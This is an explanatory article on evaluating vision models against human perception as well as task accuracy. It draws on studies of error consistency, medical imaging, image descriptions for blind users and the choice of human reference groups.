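# Evaluating vision models for human-like perception as well as accuracy

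## What task accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as an object's name or a written description. Researchers and developers usually rate these models by task accuracy, the share of test images for which the model gives the answer marked correct in the test. Since about 2020, some vision scientists and machine-learning researchers have argued for also measuring what they call human alignment. This is how closely a model's responses match a human reference, the recorded responses of people to the same images.

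"Alignment" more often means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Robbins, in *AI's vision problem*, separates that problem from the question of whether a model organises the contents of an image as people do. Human alignment in a vision model concerns only perception, so a model could agree with people about the content of every photograph and still serve a bad purpose.

### How a model produces an answer and how a test scores it

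An image classifier passes an image's pixel values through many layers of simple connected units and outputs a probability for each category on a fixed list. Its answer is the category with the highest probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections until the answers fit the labels on a large collection of photographs.

The best-known collection is ImageNet, with 1,000 categories. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, describe how a network called AlexNet, trained on 1.2 million of its images, won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The competition scored answers leniently, counting one as right if the correct category was among the model's top five. By that measure, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4% on 50,000 images absent from its training, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner.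 The best networks now err on fewer than 1% of the images.

Vision-language models learn from images and text together. Some score how well an image fits each of several phrases. Others answer a question about an image word by word, and the tester must convert the reply into something a test can score. The choice of method can decide the result. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, had eleven models rate emotional expressions in portraits that four psychology experts had also rated. On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, agreement between two experts was 0.468, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' average agreement with an individual expert was 0.425 when the researchers took the ratings from written replies, and 0.553 when they asked one yes/no question per emotion and used the probability of "yes". A model's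 answer therefore depends partly on how the tester obtains it, which is a problem for measuring both accuracy and human alignment.

A test set is a collection of images that played no part in training, each paired with a reference label, the answer the test treats as correct whether or not people would give it. For n images, with rᵢ for the model's answer to image i and gᵢ for the reference label,

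accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[rᵢ = gᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they differ. A model that matches the label on 180 of 200 images has an accuracy of 0.90.

What an accuracy score means depends on where the reference labels come from. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested models on 80 black silhouettes of objects that ten people had already tried to name. They scored each model once against the true object, which gives accuracy, and once against the answer that most of the ten people gave. When most people misread a silhouette, a model's answer can match only one of these. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was designed to test human alignment and takes its labels from human perception. A high score on a test like that already means that the model answers as people do, even if the score is called accuracy.

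### Correct, human-like, and reached in the same way

Task accuracy measures how often a model's answers are correct. It doesn't measure whether people would give the same answers, or whether the model reaches its answers the way people do.

Suppose a test set has a hundred photographs, ten of them badly blurred. People and model A name the ninety sharp ones correctly and get the ten blurred ones wrong. Model B names all the blurred ones correctly but fails on ten of the sharp ones. People and both models score 90%, but A is right and wrong on the same images as people, while B differs from them on twenty.

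All four combinations of correct and human-like occur:

| | People give the same answer | People give a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A zebra crossing a road; the model's answer is "zebra" | A child's X-ray without a fracture; the model reports none, most radiologists report one |
| **Incorrect** | A hip X-ray with a fracture that both the model and the radiologist miss | A bunch of bananas; the model's answer is "crocodile" |

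The zebra is one of the VisAlign images, which put animals in places where they seldom stand. People still name them without trouble.

The child's X-ray comes from *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which reports 86 cases in which at least five radiologists contradicted the software. The radiologists were right in 76 of these cases and the software in the other 10. In seven of those 10, the radiologists had reported a fracture that was not there. In that hospital task, disagreement with people strongly suggested that the software was wrong but did not prove it.

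Shared mistakes can be rare. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures shows excellent sensitivity*, only two of 197 hip fractures were missed by both the radiologist and the software.

Wichmann and Geirhos engineered an error by altering each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, which changed a standard network's answer to "African crocodile". They conjecture that no alteration so small could make a person see a crocodile there, which is unproven but hard to doubt.

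A two-by-two table is still crude because it doesn't show how far a wrong answer is from the human one. Robbins gives the example of a hairless cat, which a person sees as a cat. A model that relies on surface texture may label it "elephant", while one that relies more on shape might label it "tiger". Most people would find "tiger" the more understandable mistake, but accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, as does any score based only on whether the model's answer matches the human one.

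How the model arrived at its answer is harder to establish, since different processes can produce the same answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use an analogy from computing. Quicksort and Mergesort sort a list by different procedures but always produce identical output, so an observer who sees only the sorted lists cannot tell which procedure ran.

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a model that relies on either will classify it correctly, and its accuracy doesn't show which one it used. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment that separated the two, using pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People answered almost entirely by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet answered mostly by texture, at rates between 57.1% and 82.8% depending on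 their design.

If a model and people fail on unrelated images, that is good evidence that they work differently. But failing on the same images doesn't establish that they work alike, because different methods can produce the same results, as Quicksort and Mergesort do. Athreya and Malladi accept this limit and don't use their scores to make claims about internal mechanisms.

### Where the idea came from

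Looking at individual responses comes from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to perception. In 1964 David Green published a paper on how consistently listeners judge whether they have heard a sound. Geirhos and colleagues credit him with arguing that psychophysics should predict a person's response to each stimulus, not just the percentage correct over many. Green called this "molecular" psychophysics, as opposed to the "molar" kind that pools the trials. He also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good way to compare models of perception once the models became advanced enough.

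While machines recognised objects far worse than people did, researchers could learn most of what they needed from the gap in accuracy. By 2020 that gap had closed on ordinary photographs in the data that Geirhos and colleagues used, where people and ImageNet-trained networks both scored around 96%. Earlier comparisons had mostly counted how often one category was mistaken for another. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck in 2016, and Rajalingham and colleagues in 2018, compared people and models on individual images, but only after averaging across the human participants.

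Geirhos and colleagues compared individual observers trial by trial. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences, to measure error consistency, which is how much more often two observers are right and wrong on the same images than their accuracies alone would predict. On line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, sixteen networks' error consistency with people was barely above chance, while people were clearly consistent with one another. The researchers concluded that accuracy alone cannot distinguish between strategies.

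Such comparisons need images that people or models get wrong. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, warn that agreement on clear images can look high because hardly anyone makes a mistake. Much of the evidence therefore comes from photographs that researchers have distorted, for example by blurring or filtering them, to make them harder to recognise.

### Tasks in which people depend on the answer

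Green wanted to understand perception, and Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether networks resemble it. There is also a practical reason to compare models' responses with people's, regardless of what happens inside the model. Many vision models perform human-facing tasks, in which people rely on, act on or are represented by the model's output about an image. A camera that signals a machine when a bottle reaches the end of a conveyor belt does not perform this kind of task.

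Describing images to blind people is perhaps the clearest case. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI captioning tools, about three quarters of whom used them at least weekly to identify products such as packaged food. They also tested four vision-language models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best model was 98% accurate on photographs without flaws and 75% accurate on those with blur, bad framing, rotation or similar problems. Sighted people can recognise some of the packages that none of the four models fully identified. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A more lasting difficulty is that users who cannot see the picture often cannot tell a bad photo from a bad prediction. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) makes this point and reports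 that participants tended to blame their own camera work.

People can use a model to read charts in two ways. A person may ask it for a value in a graph, in which case the answer needs to be correct. Or a designer may use it to screen a chart before readers see it, in which case the model stands in for those readers, including the ones who would misread the chart. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 851 questions from six tests of chart reading. Every model's pattern of errors differed reliably from people's. The strongest of the eight was GPT-4V, released in 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the distinction between the two uses still applies.

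Human judgement is the only standard for image quality. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 20 people who had judged pairs of pictures for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference. No model matched people on all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rankings correlated strongly with people's for contrast (0.79, where 1 means the same order) but barely for colourfulness (0.11). Each correlation is based on only seven ways of processing the pictures, so the exact values deserve little weight.

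Image generators made the 2,500 portraits in the expression-recognition test that Hallmen and colleagues used, so there are no real feelings to check answers against. The ratings record what observers perceive in a face, and observers differ. For one portrait, an expert rated "relief" at the maximum of 7 while two others marked it absent.

Questions in radiology have correct answers, so accuracy rightly comes first. But *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* shows that readers with equal accuracy can make different errors. Software alone and radiologists who could consult it both reached 96.5% accuracy per patient. The software found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the software missed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that even a more accurate reader may get cases wrong that a less accurate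 one gets right.

### Four kinds of comparison

Researchers compare models with people in four main ways. The most direct is to check whether they get the same images wrong and, when they do, whether they give the same wrong answer.

A second method looks for decision boundaries, the images at which an answer switches from one category to another. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) generated pictures that gradually change from a duck into a rabbit, and found that people and classifiers switch at different points along the series.

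Evaluations can also compare a model's uncertainty with people's. Lee and colleagues collected 134 people's answers to each of their cropped or corrupted animal pictures and let them decline to name the animal. Researchers can compare the spread of those answers with the probabilities a model gives.

Similarity judgements don't need a correct answer. A researcher can show a model three objects, such as a mug, a glass and a bowl, ask which two belong together, and check whether it chooses the same pair as people do.

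## Reasons to report human alignment, and reasons not to maximise it

All of these comparisons are more expensive than an accuracy test because they require collecting responses from people. They would be unnecessary if more accurate models were always more human-like, but *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models gained accuracy without consistently coming closer to human similarity judgements. Supporters of reporting human alignment give four main reasons, which vary in strength and don't all justify trying to increase alignment.

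### Equal accuracy can hide different strategies

Two models can reach the same accuracy by relying on different features, such as a cat's outline or its fur. Images that the models receive later may contain one of these features without the other. People recognise objects well despite most such changes. If all this is true, a model that makes mistakes on the same images as people is more likely to cope with new images, and accuracy on the original test set does not measure this advantage.

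Xu and colleagues' results support the third premise. When they distorted photographs, people's accuracy varied less across distortions than the models' did. The researchers also compare how much a distortion affects models and people to work out what a model relies on. If a distortion lowers a model's accuracy more than people's, the model probably depends on features that the distortion destroys. If it lowers the model's accuracy less, the model uses features that people ignore or give little weight.

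A sceptic can reply that a developer who worries about blur can measure accuracy on blurred photographs directly, without knowing how well people would do on them. Besides, a strategy unlike people's may be better, as when a model can still recognise objects under a distortion that stops people from recognising them.

Both points are fair, but nobody can list every change in advance, so a developer still needs some way to choose which further tests to run. A strange pattern of errors is a useful clue, but only a clue, because any comparison with people also covers a limited set of images. For example, a model that matches people on blurred images may still differ from them on foggy ones.

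### Supervisors need to foresee mistakes

People who supervise a model rarely have time to check every output, so they have to guess where it is likely to be wrong. They base these guesses partly on what they would find hard themselves. A model that fails on images people find hard should therefore be easier to supervise than an equally accurate one that fails on images they find easy.

There is some evidence for each step. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarises work from 2019 in which teams performed better when people accurately understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI's accuracy stayed the same. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants given no explanation expected a classifier to be right in 73% of trials on a task they found easy. The paper interprets this as people projecting their own view of the image onto the AI.

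A few studies have measured how well people predict a vision model's errors. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people saw questions about images and predicted whether a model they had never used would answer correctly. They were right about 60% of the time and too optimistic, expecting success on about 75% of the questions. Experience may help, since *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) mentions a specialist in such models who predicted 80% of outcomes correctly, against 60% for a computer-vision researcher from outside the specialism, but that is one person each. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), however, people still expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated after seeing evidence that they were not.

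These studies show that people are poor at predicting models' errors and would benefit from doing it better. They don't test whether human-like errors are easier to predict, so the evidence for this central step of the argument is thin. Testing it would require asking people to predict the errors of two equally accurate vision models, one that makes human-like mistakes and one that doesn't.

A serious objection is that a tool can be predictable without being human-like. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which people use without hesitation although it is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. In the paper's experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid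 for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of failures rose. Bids did not differ reliably by which diagrams the tool failed on, averaging 23 cents after failures on the simplest and 25 cents after failures on the most complex.

The experiment measured whether people were willing to use a tool, not how well they could predict it. The task was drawing diagrams rather than recognising images, and the failures followed a pattern that was easy to learn. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that people need an AI to fail as they do. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can generalise from fewer examples when a tool behaves as they expect. If so, human-like errors would matter most to occasional users, who have no time to learn a model's oddities, and much less to people who work with the same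 model every day.

### Whether people can understand what a model responds to

Supervision would also be easier if people could tell what in an image a model is responding to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people could do this for six vision transformers, a common type of image network. They extracted features from each model, meaning internal patterns of activity that respond to something particular, such as part of an object. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded. They then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 participants and about 13,400 responses.

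The most accurate models were not the easiest to understand. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 out of 100, a model trained in the older way on labelled photographs scored 86, and DINOv2, a newer general-purpose model, scored 71. People described DINOv2's features with the most confidence. Across the six models, the rank correlation between clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Clicking scores had a correlation of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on another with how well a model matched people's broad similarity judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. They had no clear relation to how well it matched finer similarity judgements.

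With only six models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real link between capability and interpretability, in either direction. The positive result is also fragile, because it passes that threshold on only one of the two datasets. A better test changes only the model's alignment. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* did this with DINOv2 and found that a version tuned to human similarity judgements was significantly more interpretable than both the original and its successor, DINOv3. This is encouraging for supporters of alignment, but it comes from only one tuned model.

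### A stand-in has to respond as viewers would

Suppose a designer uses a model to check what readers would conclude from a chart, and 40 out of 100 readers would see a dramatic rise because the axis is shortened. A model that always reads the axis correctly would miss this problem, so it would be less useful here than a less accurate model that misreads the chart as people do. *HumanDec* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which an observer mistakes a bear in a degraded photograph for a dog. A model that predicts people's choices has to give some probability to "dog", even though that answer is wrong.

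The argument also applies to alt text, the written description that a screen reader reads aloud in place of an image. One purpose of alt text is to convey what a sighted person would notice. If the image is an optical illusion in which straight lines look bent, a description that mentions only straight lines leaves out the effect the image was posted to show.

But alt text also illustrates a reason not to maximise human alignment. A blind shopper who photographs a tin wants to know what it contains, and a caption that repeats a sighted shopper's likely mistake is useless to them. Another difficulty is statistical, because people are right about most images and a model can therefore predict most of their answers just by being right. *HumanDec* found that, on one set of images, models trained on correct labels generally predicted people's choices better overall than models trained on human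 responses.

An overall score is the wrong test for a stand-in, though, if its purpose is to find images that people misread. The correct answer does not predict how people respond to those images, and *HumanDec* found that human responses carried information about particular images that the alternatives it tried did not supply. So the argument is sound for screening but holds only in part for description. It needs less experimental support than the others because it follows from the purpose of a stand-in, but experiments have to settle whether any particular model is good enough.

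### Training towards human judgements can improve other abilities

Human judgements may contain information that ordinary labels lack, so tuning a model towards them could improve abilities that nobody tuned it for. The main early test is *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* by Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024). They used NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 sets of three generated images: a reference and two variations on it. Several people judged which variation looked more like the reference, and the dataset includes only the sets on which they all agreed.

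A vision model represents each image as a long list of numbers, and the distance between two lists shows how similar the model treats the images as being. Sundaram and colleagues adjusted each model to reduce a penalty:

penalty = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to the rejected image − distance to the chosen image))

If the distance is 0.30 to the image people rejected and 0.28 to the one they chose, the gap is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.03. The penalty is zero once the chosen image is closer by at least 0.05.

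The tuned models did better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, at estimating depth in 27 of 36, and at dividing a picture into labelled regions in 16 of 20. They were also better at finding other photographs of the same garment. They mostly did worse at standard classification of natural photographs. The researchers suspect that tuning makes the models represent similar-looking images more alike, which makes classification harder when those images belong to different categories.

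The effect of tuning depended heavily on the kind of judgement used. Tuning on the same amount of data from an odd-one-out task about everyday objects made counting and garment retrieval worse overall. Triplets built from ImageNet labels changed little, which suggests that the gains from NIGHTS did not come merely from extra training. Too much tuning also hurt garment retrieval, which peaked early and declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above its starting point.

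Newer tests are also mixed. *Beginning with You* (2025) used the NIGHTS judgements at the start of a vision-language model's training instead of the end, and reports better results across 29 classification tests and two retrieval tests. The earlier models did worse on classification, so the timing may matter. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes another way to limit such losses, called gLocal, which moves a model's overall arrangement of images towards human judgements while preserving the relations between close neighbours. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) introduced AligNet, a tuning method that improved robustness, and found only slight changes in how its models compared small image patches.

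Tuning models to brain recordings has lowered their task accuracy by more than it raised their alignment scores. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), one network's alignment score rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while its task accuracy fell from 0.783 to 0.769, and four other networks also gained alignment and lost accuracy. The trade-off was more favourable in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026), which took models that predict brain activity and tuned them to individual people's similarity judgements. Agreement with those judgements rose by a much larger percentage than the accuracy of the brain predictions fell, though the effect on accuracy varied widely from person to person.

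This is the weakest of the four arguments for reporting alignment. It is a reason to use a training method, and if that method improves counting, a counting test will show it. An alignment score adds only a check on whether the tuning did what its designers intended.

### Mistakes that differ can cancel out

The case against maximising alignment begins with the obvious point that human errors are still errors. If a person misreads an image, a second opinion with the same misreading is no help. In the ideal case, a team gives the right answer whenever either member has it, so

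best possible team accuracy = 1 − share of images that both members get wrong

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, calculated this for thirteen classifiers and three human annotators on small photographs in ten categories. One classifier was right on 84.96% of the images and one person on 81.88%, and together they could reach at most 95.82%. The same classifier paired with a second one could reach at most 92.34%, even though the second classifier was more accurate than the person, scoring 89.95% alone.

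The overlap in errors explains why. If their errors were independent, the person and the classifier would both be wrong on 2.7% of the images, but they were both wrong on 4.2%. The two classifiers would both be wrong on 1.5%, but they were both wrong on 7.7%, about five times as many.

Nobody knows in advance whether the person or the classifier is right, so Liu and colleagues tried a simple rule that takes the person's answer whenever the classifier's confidence is low. This raised even the best classifier's accuracy, from 89.95% to 92.66%. But they had deliberately trained the classifiers on labels full of human mistakes. Models trained on clean labels score far higher on these photographs, so a person can add much less.

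Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, give a general account of the same effect. They treat evidence as a collection of cues and define overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If a person and an AI are each right 76% of the time on yes/no questions, then by their formula the pair is right 84% of the time when λ is 0, 79% when it is 0.5, and 76% when it is 1, where the AI adds nothing. People who overlook the overlap count the shared evidence twice, and when the overlap is large, a more capable AI can then make them less accurate. The researchers tested their framework on text questions, so applying it to images is an inference.

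A model that makes different mistakes from people helps them only if they can tell when to overrule it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the AI had answered correctly. Where the AI was wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was too small to distinguish from chance. The argument about supervision therefore applies here too, and it conflicts with the case for different mistakes. The most useful partner would make mistakes that people don't make but can easily spot. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) takes a step in that direction by training a second model to separate routine, human-like errors from severe ones that a person would rarely make, so that correction can focus on the severe errors without changing the first model.

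### Breast screening: the goal is to find cancer

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

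Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Slightly fewer cancers were diagnosed after a clear result with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI support was no worse, which was the trial's main aim. AI support also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

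None of these outcomes measures how often the software agreed with a radiologist, and they shouldn't, because software that copied radiologists perfectly would miss every cancer they miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that the software found 68.3% of cancers and the first radiologist 68.6% when the software was set to clear the same share of healthy women. Yet 122 of the 305 cancers diagnosed after a clear screening had received the software's top score, and 69 of the 949 that radiologists did find had not. An agreement score would count all 191 cases equally as disagreements, although the 122 are the reason to want the software. The top score is not a diagnosis, since more than 1,100 women without cancer also received it.

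Disagreement between software and radiologists also has drawbacks. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, software found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women against 7.54 for the first human reader, but it also recalled 6.5% of women for further examination, against 5.5%. Radiologists can also make mistakes by following software. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a test on 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support, radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without it and missed 39 that they had found, but they raised far fewer false alarms. The Swedish result is therefore evidence for one well-designed way of combining software and radiologists, and doesn't show that every model with different errors will help.

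### Human judgements carry social bias

Sundaram and colleagues also warn that human preferences may reflect unwanted biases, and that a narrow group of annotators can pass its own biases on to a model. Suppose viewers tend to judge the same neutral expression as angrier on dark-skinned faces. A model that predicts how an advertisement will come across should reproduce that tendency, because the advertiser needs the warning, but a model that describes photographs to blind people should not. The same alignment score would be good in one product and bad in the other, so interpreting it requires knowing what the model is for.

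### What an alignment score is for in different tasks

Some tasks require a model to predict human responses, such as how people are likely to misread a chart or which of two pictures they will prefer. Human alignment is the main result for these tasks, and developers have good reason to raise it. Buyers can use the score to judge how far the model can replace a panel of viewers, provided that developers also state whose responses the model was compared with.

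In other tasks the target is an external truth. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* counts cancer as present if a biopsy confirmed it, and as absent if 24 months of follow-up found none. Accuracy against that standard should decide which model a clinic uses. Comparing the software's errors with radiologists' is still useful, because it shows which cancers both would miss and which a second reader could catch. But an alignment score should not be a target in either direction, and a low score can simply mean that the model is worse than people.

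Some tasks need both accuracy and human-like perception. A description of an image for a blind person has to be true and also convey what a viewer would notice. In content moderation, whether a picture counts as a threat depends on both what it shows and how people interpret it. Accuracy and human alignment should be scored separately for these tasks, because in a combined score human-like statements could make up for false ones. The most informative images are those on which the correct answer and the usual human answer differ. Developers have to decide which answer the model should give for each use, and it should be the correct one where a false statement could hurt someone, as with an allergen on a food label.

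## Choosing the human reference

The typical human answer to an image depends partly on how researchers collect responses. They choose the participants, word the question, set the viewing time and combine the replies, and each choice can change a model's alignment score even when the model stays the same. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers have been much more sceptical about machines' performance than about their own methods of selecting and scoring the human side of the comparison. The paper warns of "anthropofabulation", a bias in which people judge machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

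### Who answers

People's answers can depend on their culture, even when the question is about colour. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) asked 325 people, most of them young Spanish speakers, to match words to the 480 colours on the board of a party game. Participants overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor", although real tractors are more often green or red. The researchers had picked the word because a popular song in Spanish features a yellow tractor. A model that chooses green is wrong by this reference, but it might be right if the reference came from people who had never heard the song.

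The researchers also removed nine participants who reported colour blindness. This barely changed the results, but the reference now describes only people with typical colour vision. A designer checking whether a colour-coded map works for everyone would also need data from colour-blind people.

The expertise of the human reference group also matters. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study that tested 652 physicians on a pool of 1,117 cases. An AI model outperformed the less experienced clinicians but did not match the experts, so whether it had reached "human level" depended on which clinicians it was compared with. The study measured accuracy, but the choice of group also matters for alignment, since a model can share a novice's mistakes without sharing an expert's.

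Online studies recruit people quickly, but some participants click without looking. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, ran an online test of facial expressions and kept 66 of 100 participants, dropping those who did badly on ten check trials. Some filter is necessary, but if the check pictures also show expressions, a strict one may remove attentive people who read faces unusually, which would make the remaining group look more uniform than the public.

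Which people make a sensible reference depends on how the model will be used. A model that stands in for the readers of a chart needs a reference from those readers. A model that describes photographs to blind people needs a reference from both sighted people, who can report what a viewer would notice, and blind users, who alone can judge whether the description helped them.

### The question people answer

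A standard image classifier has to choose a label from a fixed list, while a person can say anything. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), discusses a meaningless pattern that networks trained on ImageNet label "crossword puzzle". A person might describe it as black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, and so seem to disagree completely with the networks. But when Zhou and Firestone made people choose between the network's label and others from its list, people picked the network's label more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed the experiment with different statistics, and the paper's reviewers noted that the results still showed some agreement above chance.

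Part of the apparent difference therefore came from the answer format. The agreement shows only that people consider "crossword puzzle" the best label on offer, not that they see one. Estimates of how alike people and models are can be too high with forced choice and too low with free naming.

Free naming also leaves the tester to decide which answers count as the same. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) had three vision-language models name skin conditions in their own words, then used software to match the names to a list of 370 categories. The software matched every diagnosis from two of the models but only 89.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to use more specific terms. Unmatched diagnoses counted as wrong, so that model's score was lower partly because of the terms it used.

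Letting experts answer "cannot tell" matters most on hard images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) let six dermatologists choose "Other" when they were unsure about a skin lesion, then left those answers out of the analysis. Suppose four of ten experts answer "melanoma", two answer "mole" and four cannot tell. Melanoma has 40% of the votes, but 67% if the researcher drops the undecided experts. A model that gives melanoma a 67% probability would then appear to match the experts perfectly, even though six of the ten did not diagnose melanoma.

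Answers to similarity questions depend on what else is on the screen. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used data from people who saw one picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. In one example, the central picture was a deer, and people's choices grouped a dog with a horse-drawn cart and left out a canoe. A model that ignored the deer grouped the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles, and left out the dog.

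The researchers then let the central picture change how much weight the model gave to different features. This improved its predictions of people's choices by up to 15% compared with a version that ignored context. The gain appeared in all three models they tried and in versions already tuned to human judgements. Since every participant saw a central picture, the data don't show directly what people would have chosen without one.

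In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) did vary the context in which people rated the similarity of medical pathology images and of household items. Models trained on ratings from different contexts differed widely in performance. The conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Both studies suggest that a model's similarity score means little unless the tester also reports what people were looking at when they judged similarity.

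### Viewing time, screens and practice

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence on viewing time in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They made 147 images of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated into odd positions, and asked 24 people to choose between two names for each object they saw. Half the participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further visual processing. Everyone then repeated the task with no time limit and took about two seconds per image. The models chose between the same two names, so guessing would score 50%.

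| | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

On unusual poses, the five networks are about as accurate as people who see each image for 40 milliseconds, but more than 30 points less accurate than people who can take their time. By contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, is far more accurate than people limited to 40 milliseconds and about as accurate as people without that limit. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier concluded that networks were closing the gap with people on distorted images, but they showed people each image for 200 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that this time limit is one reason their own conclusion differs.

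People and the networks were equally accurate at 40 milliseconds, but the networks' mistakes resembled one another's more than they resembled people's. For example, the networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. The researchers had chosen almost half of the rotated images because they had fooled another network, which probably exaggerated this result. But on the other rotated images, the best of the five networks reached only 82%, while people without a time limit were almost perfect.

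Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, which comes from linguistics, helps to interpret these results. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats, which suggests that they expect it to fall. Similarly, a person who cannot name a rotated violin after 40 milliseconds still has the ability to recognise it, as the untimed test shows.

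To separate the two, Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. One experiment put a simulated human retina in front of several networks and searched for small changes to a photograph of a cat that would make them answer "dog". The changes that worked also made the cat look more like a dog to people. This suggests that some differences between people and networks come from the eye rather than from how they recognise objects. Other differences remain even when the test is fair. Networks of that period could not reliably judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people found easy, even though both had the same two answers to choose from.

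Competence matters for the scientific claim that a network sees as people do, but someone choosing a model for a product needs to know about performance in conditions like the product's. If moderators glance at each picture for a second, the reference should come from people who do the same. Firestone also points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly score badly on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, which ranks models by how closely they match human behaviour and brain activity. A low alignment score can therefore reflect the test conditions as well as a difference in vision.

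Screens can also cause people and models to receive different inputs. In the colour study, people used their own phones and computers, which display colours slightly differently, while the models received exact values. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues argue that human vision compensates, so people see a red as red on any screen. That is reasonable for broad categories, but their main scores depend on exact shades, for which differences between screens matter more. Firestone notes that some alterations that change a network's answer are too small for an ordinary display to show, so people can't respond to them.

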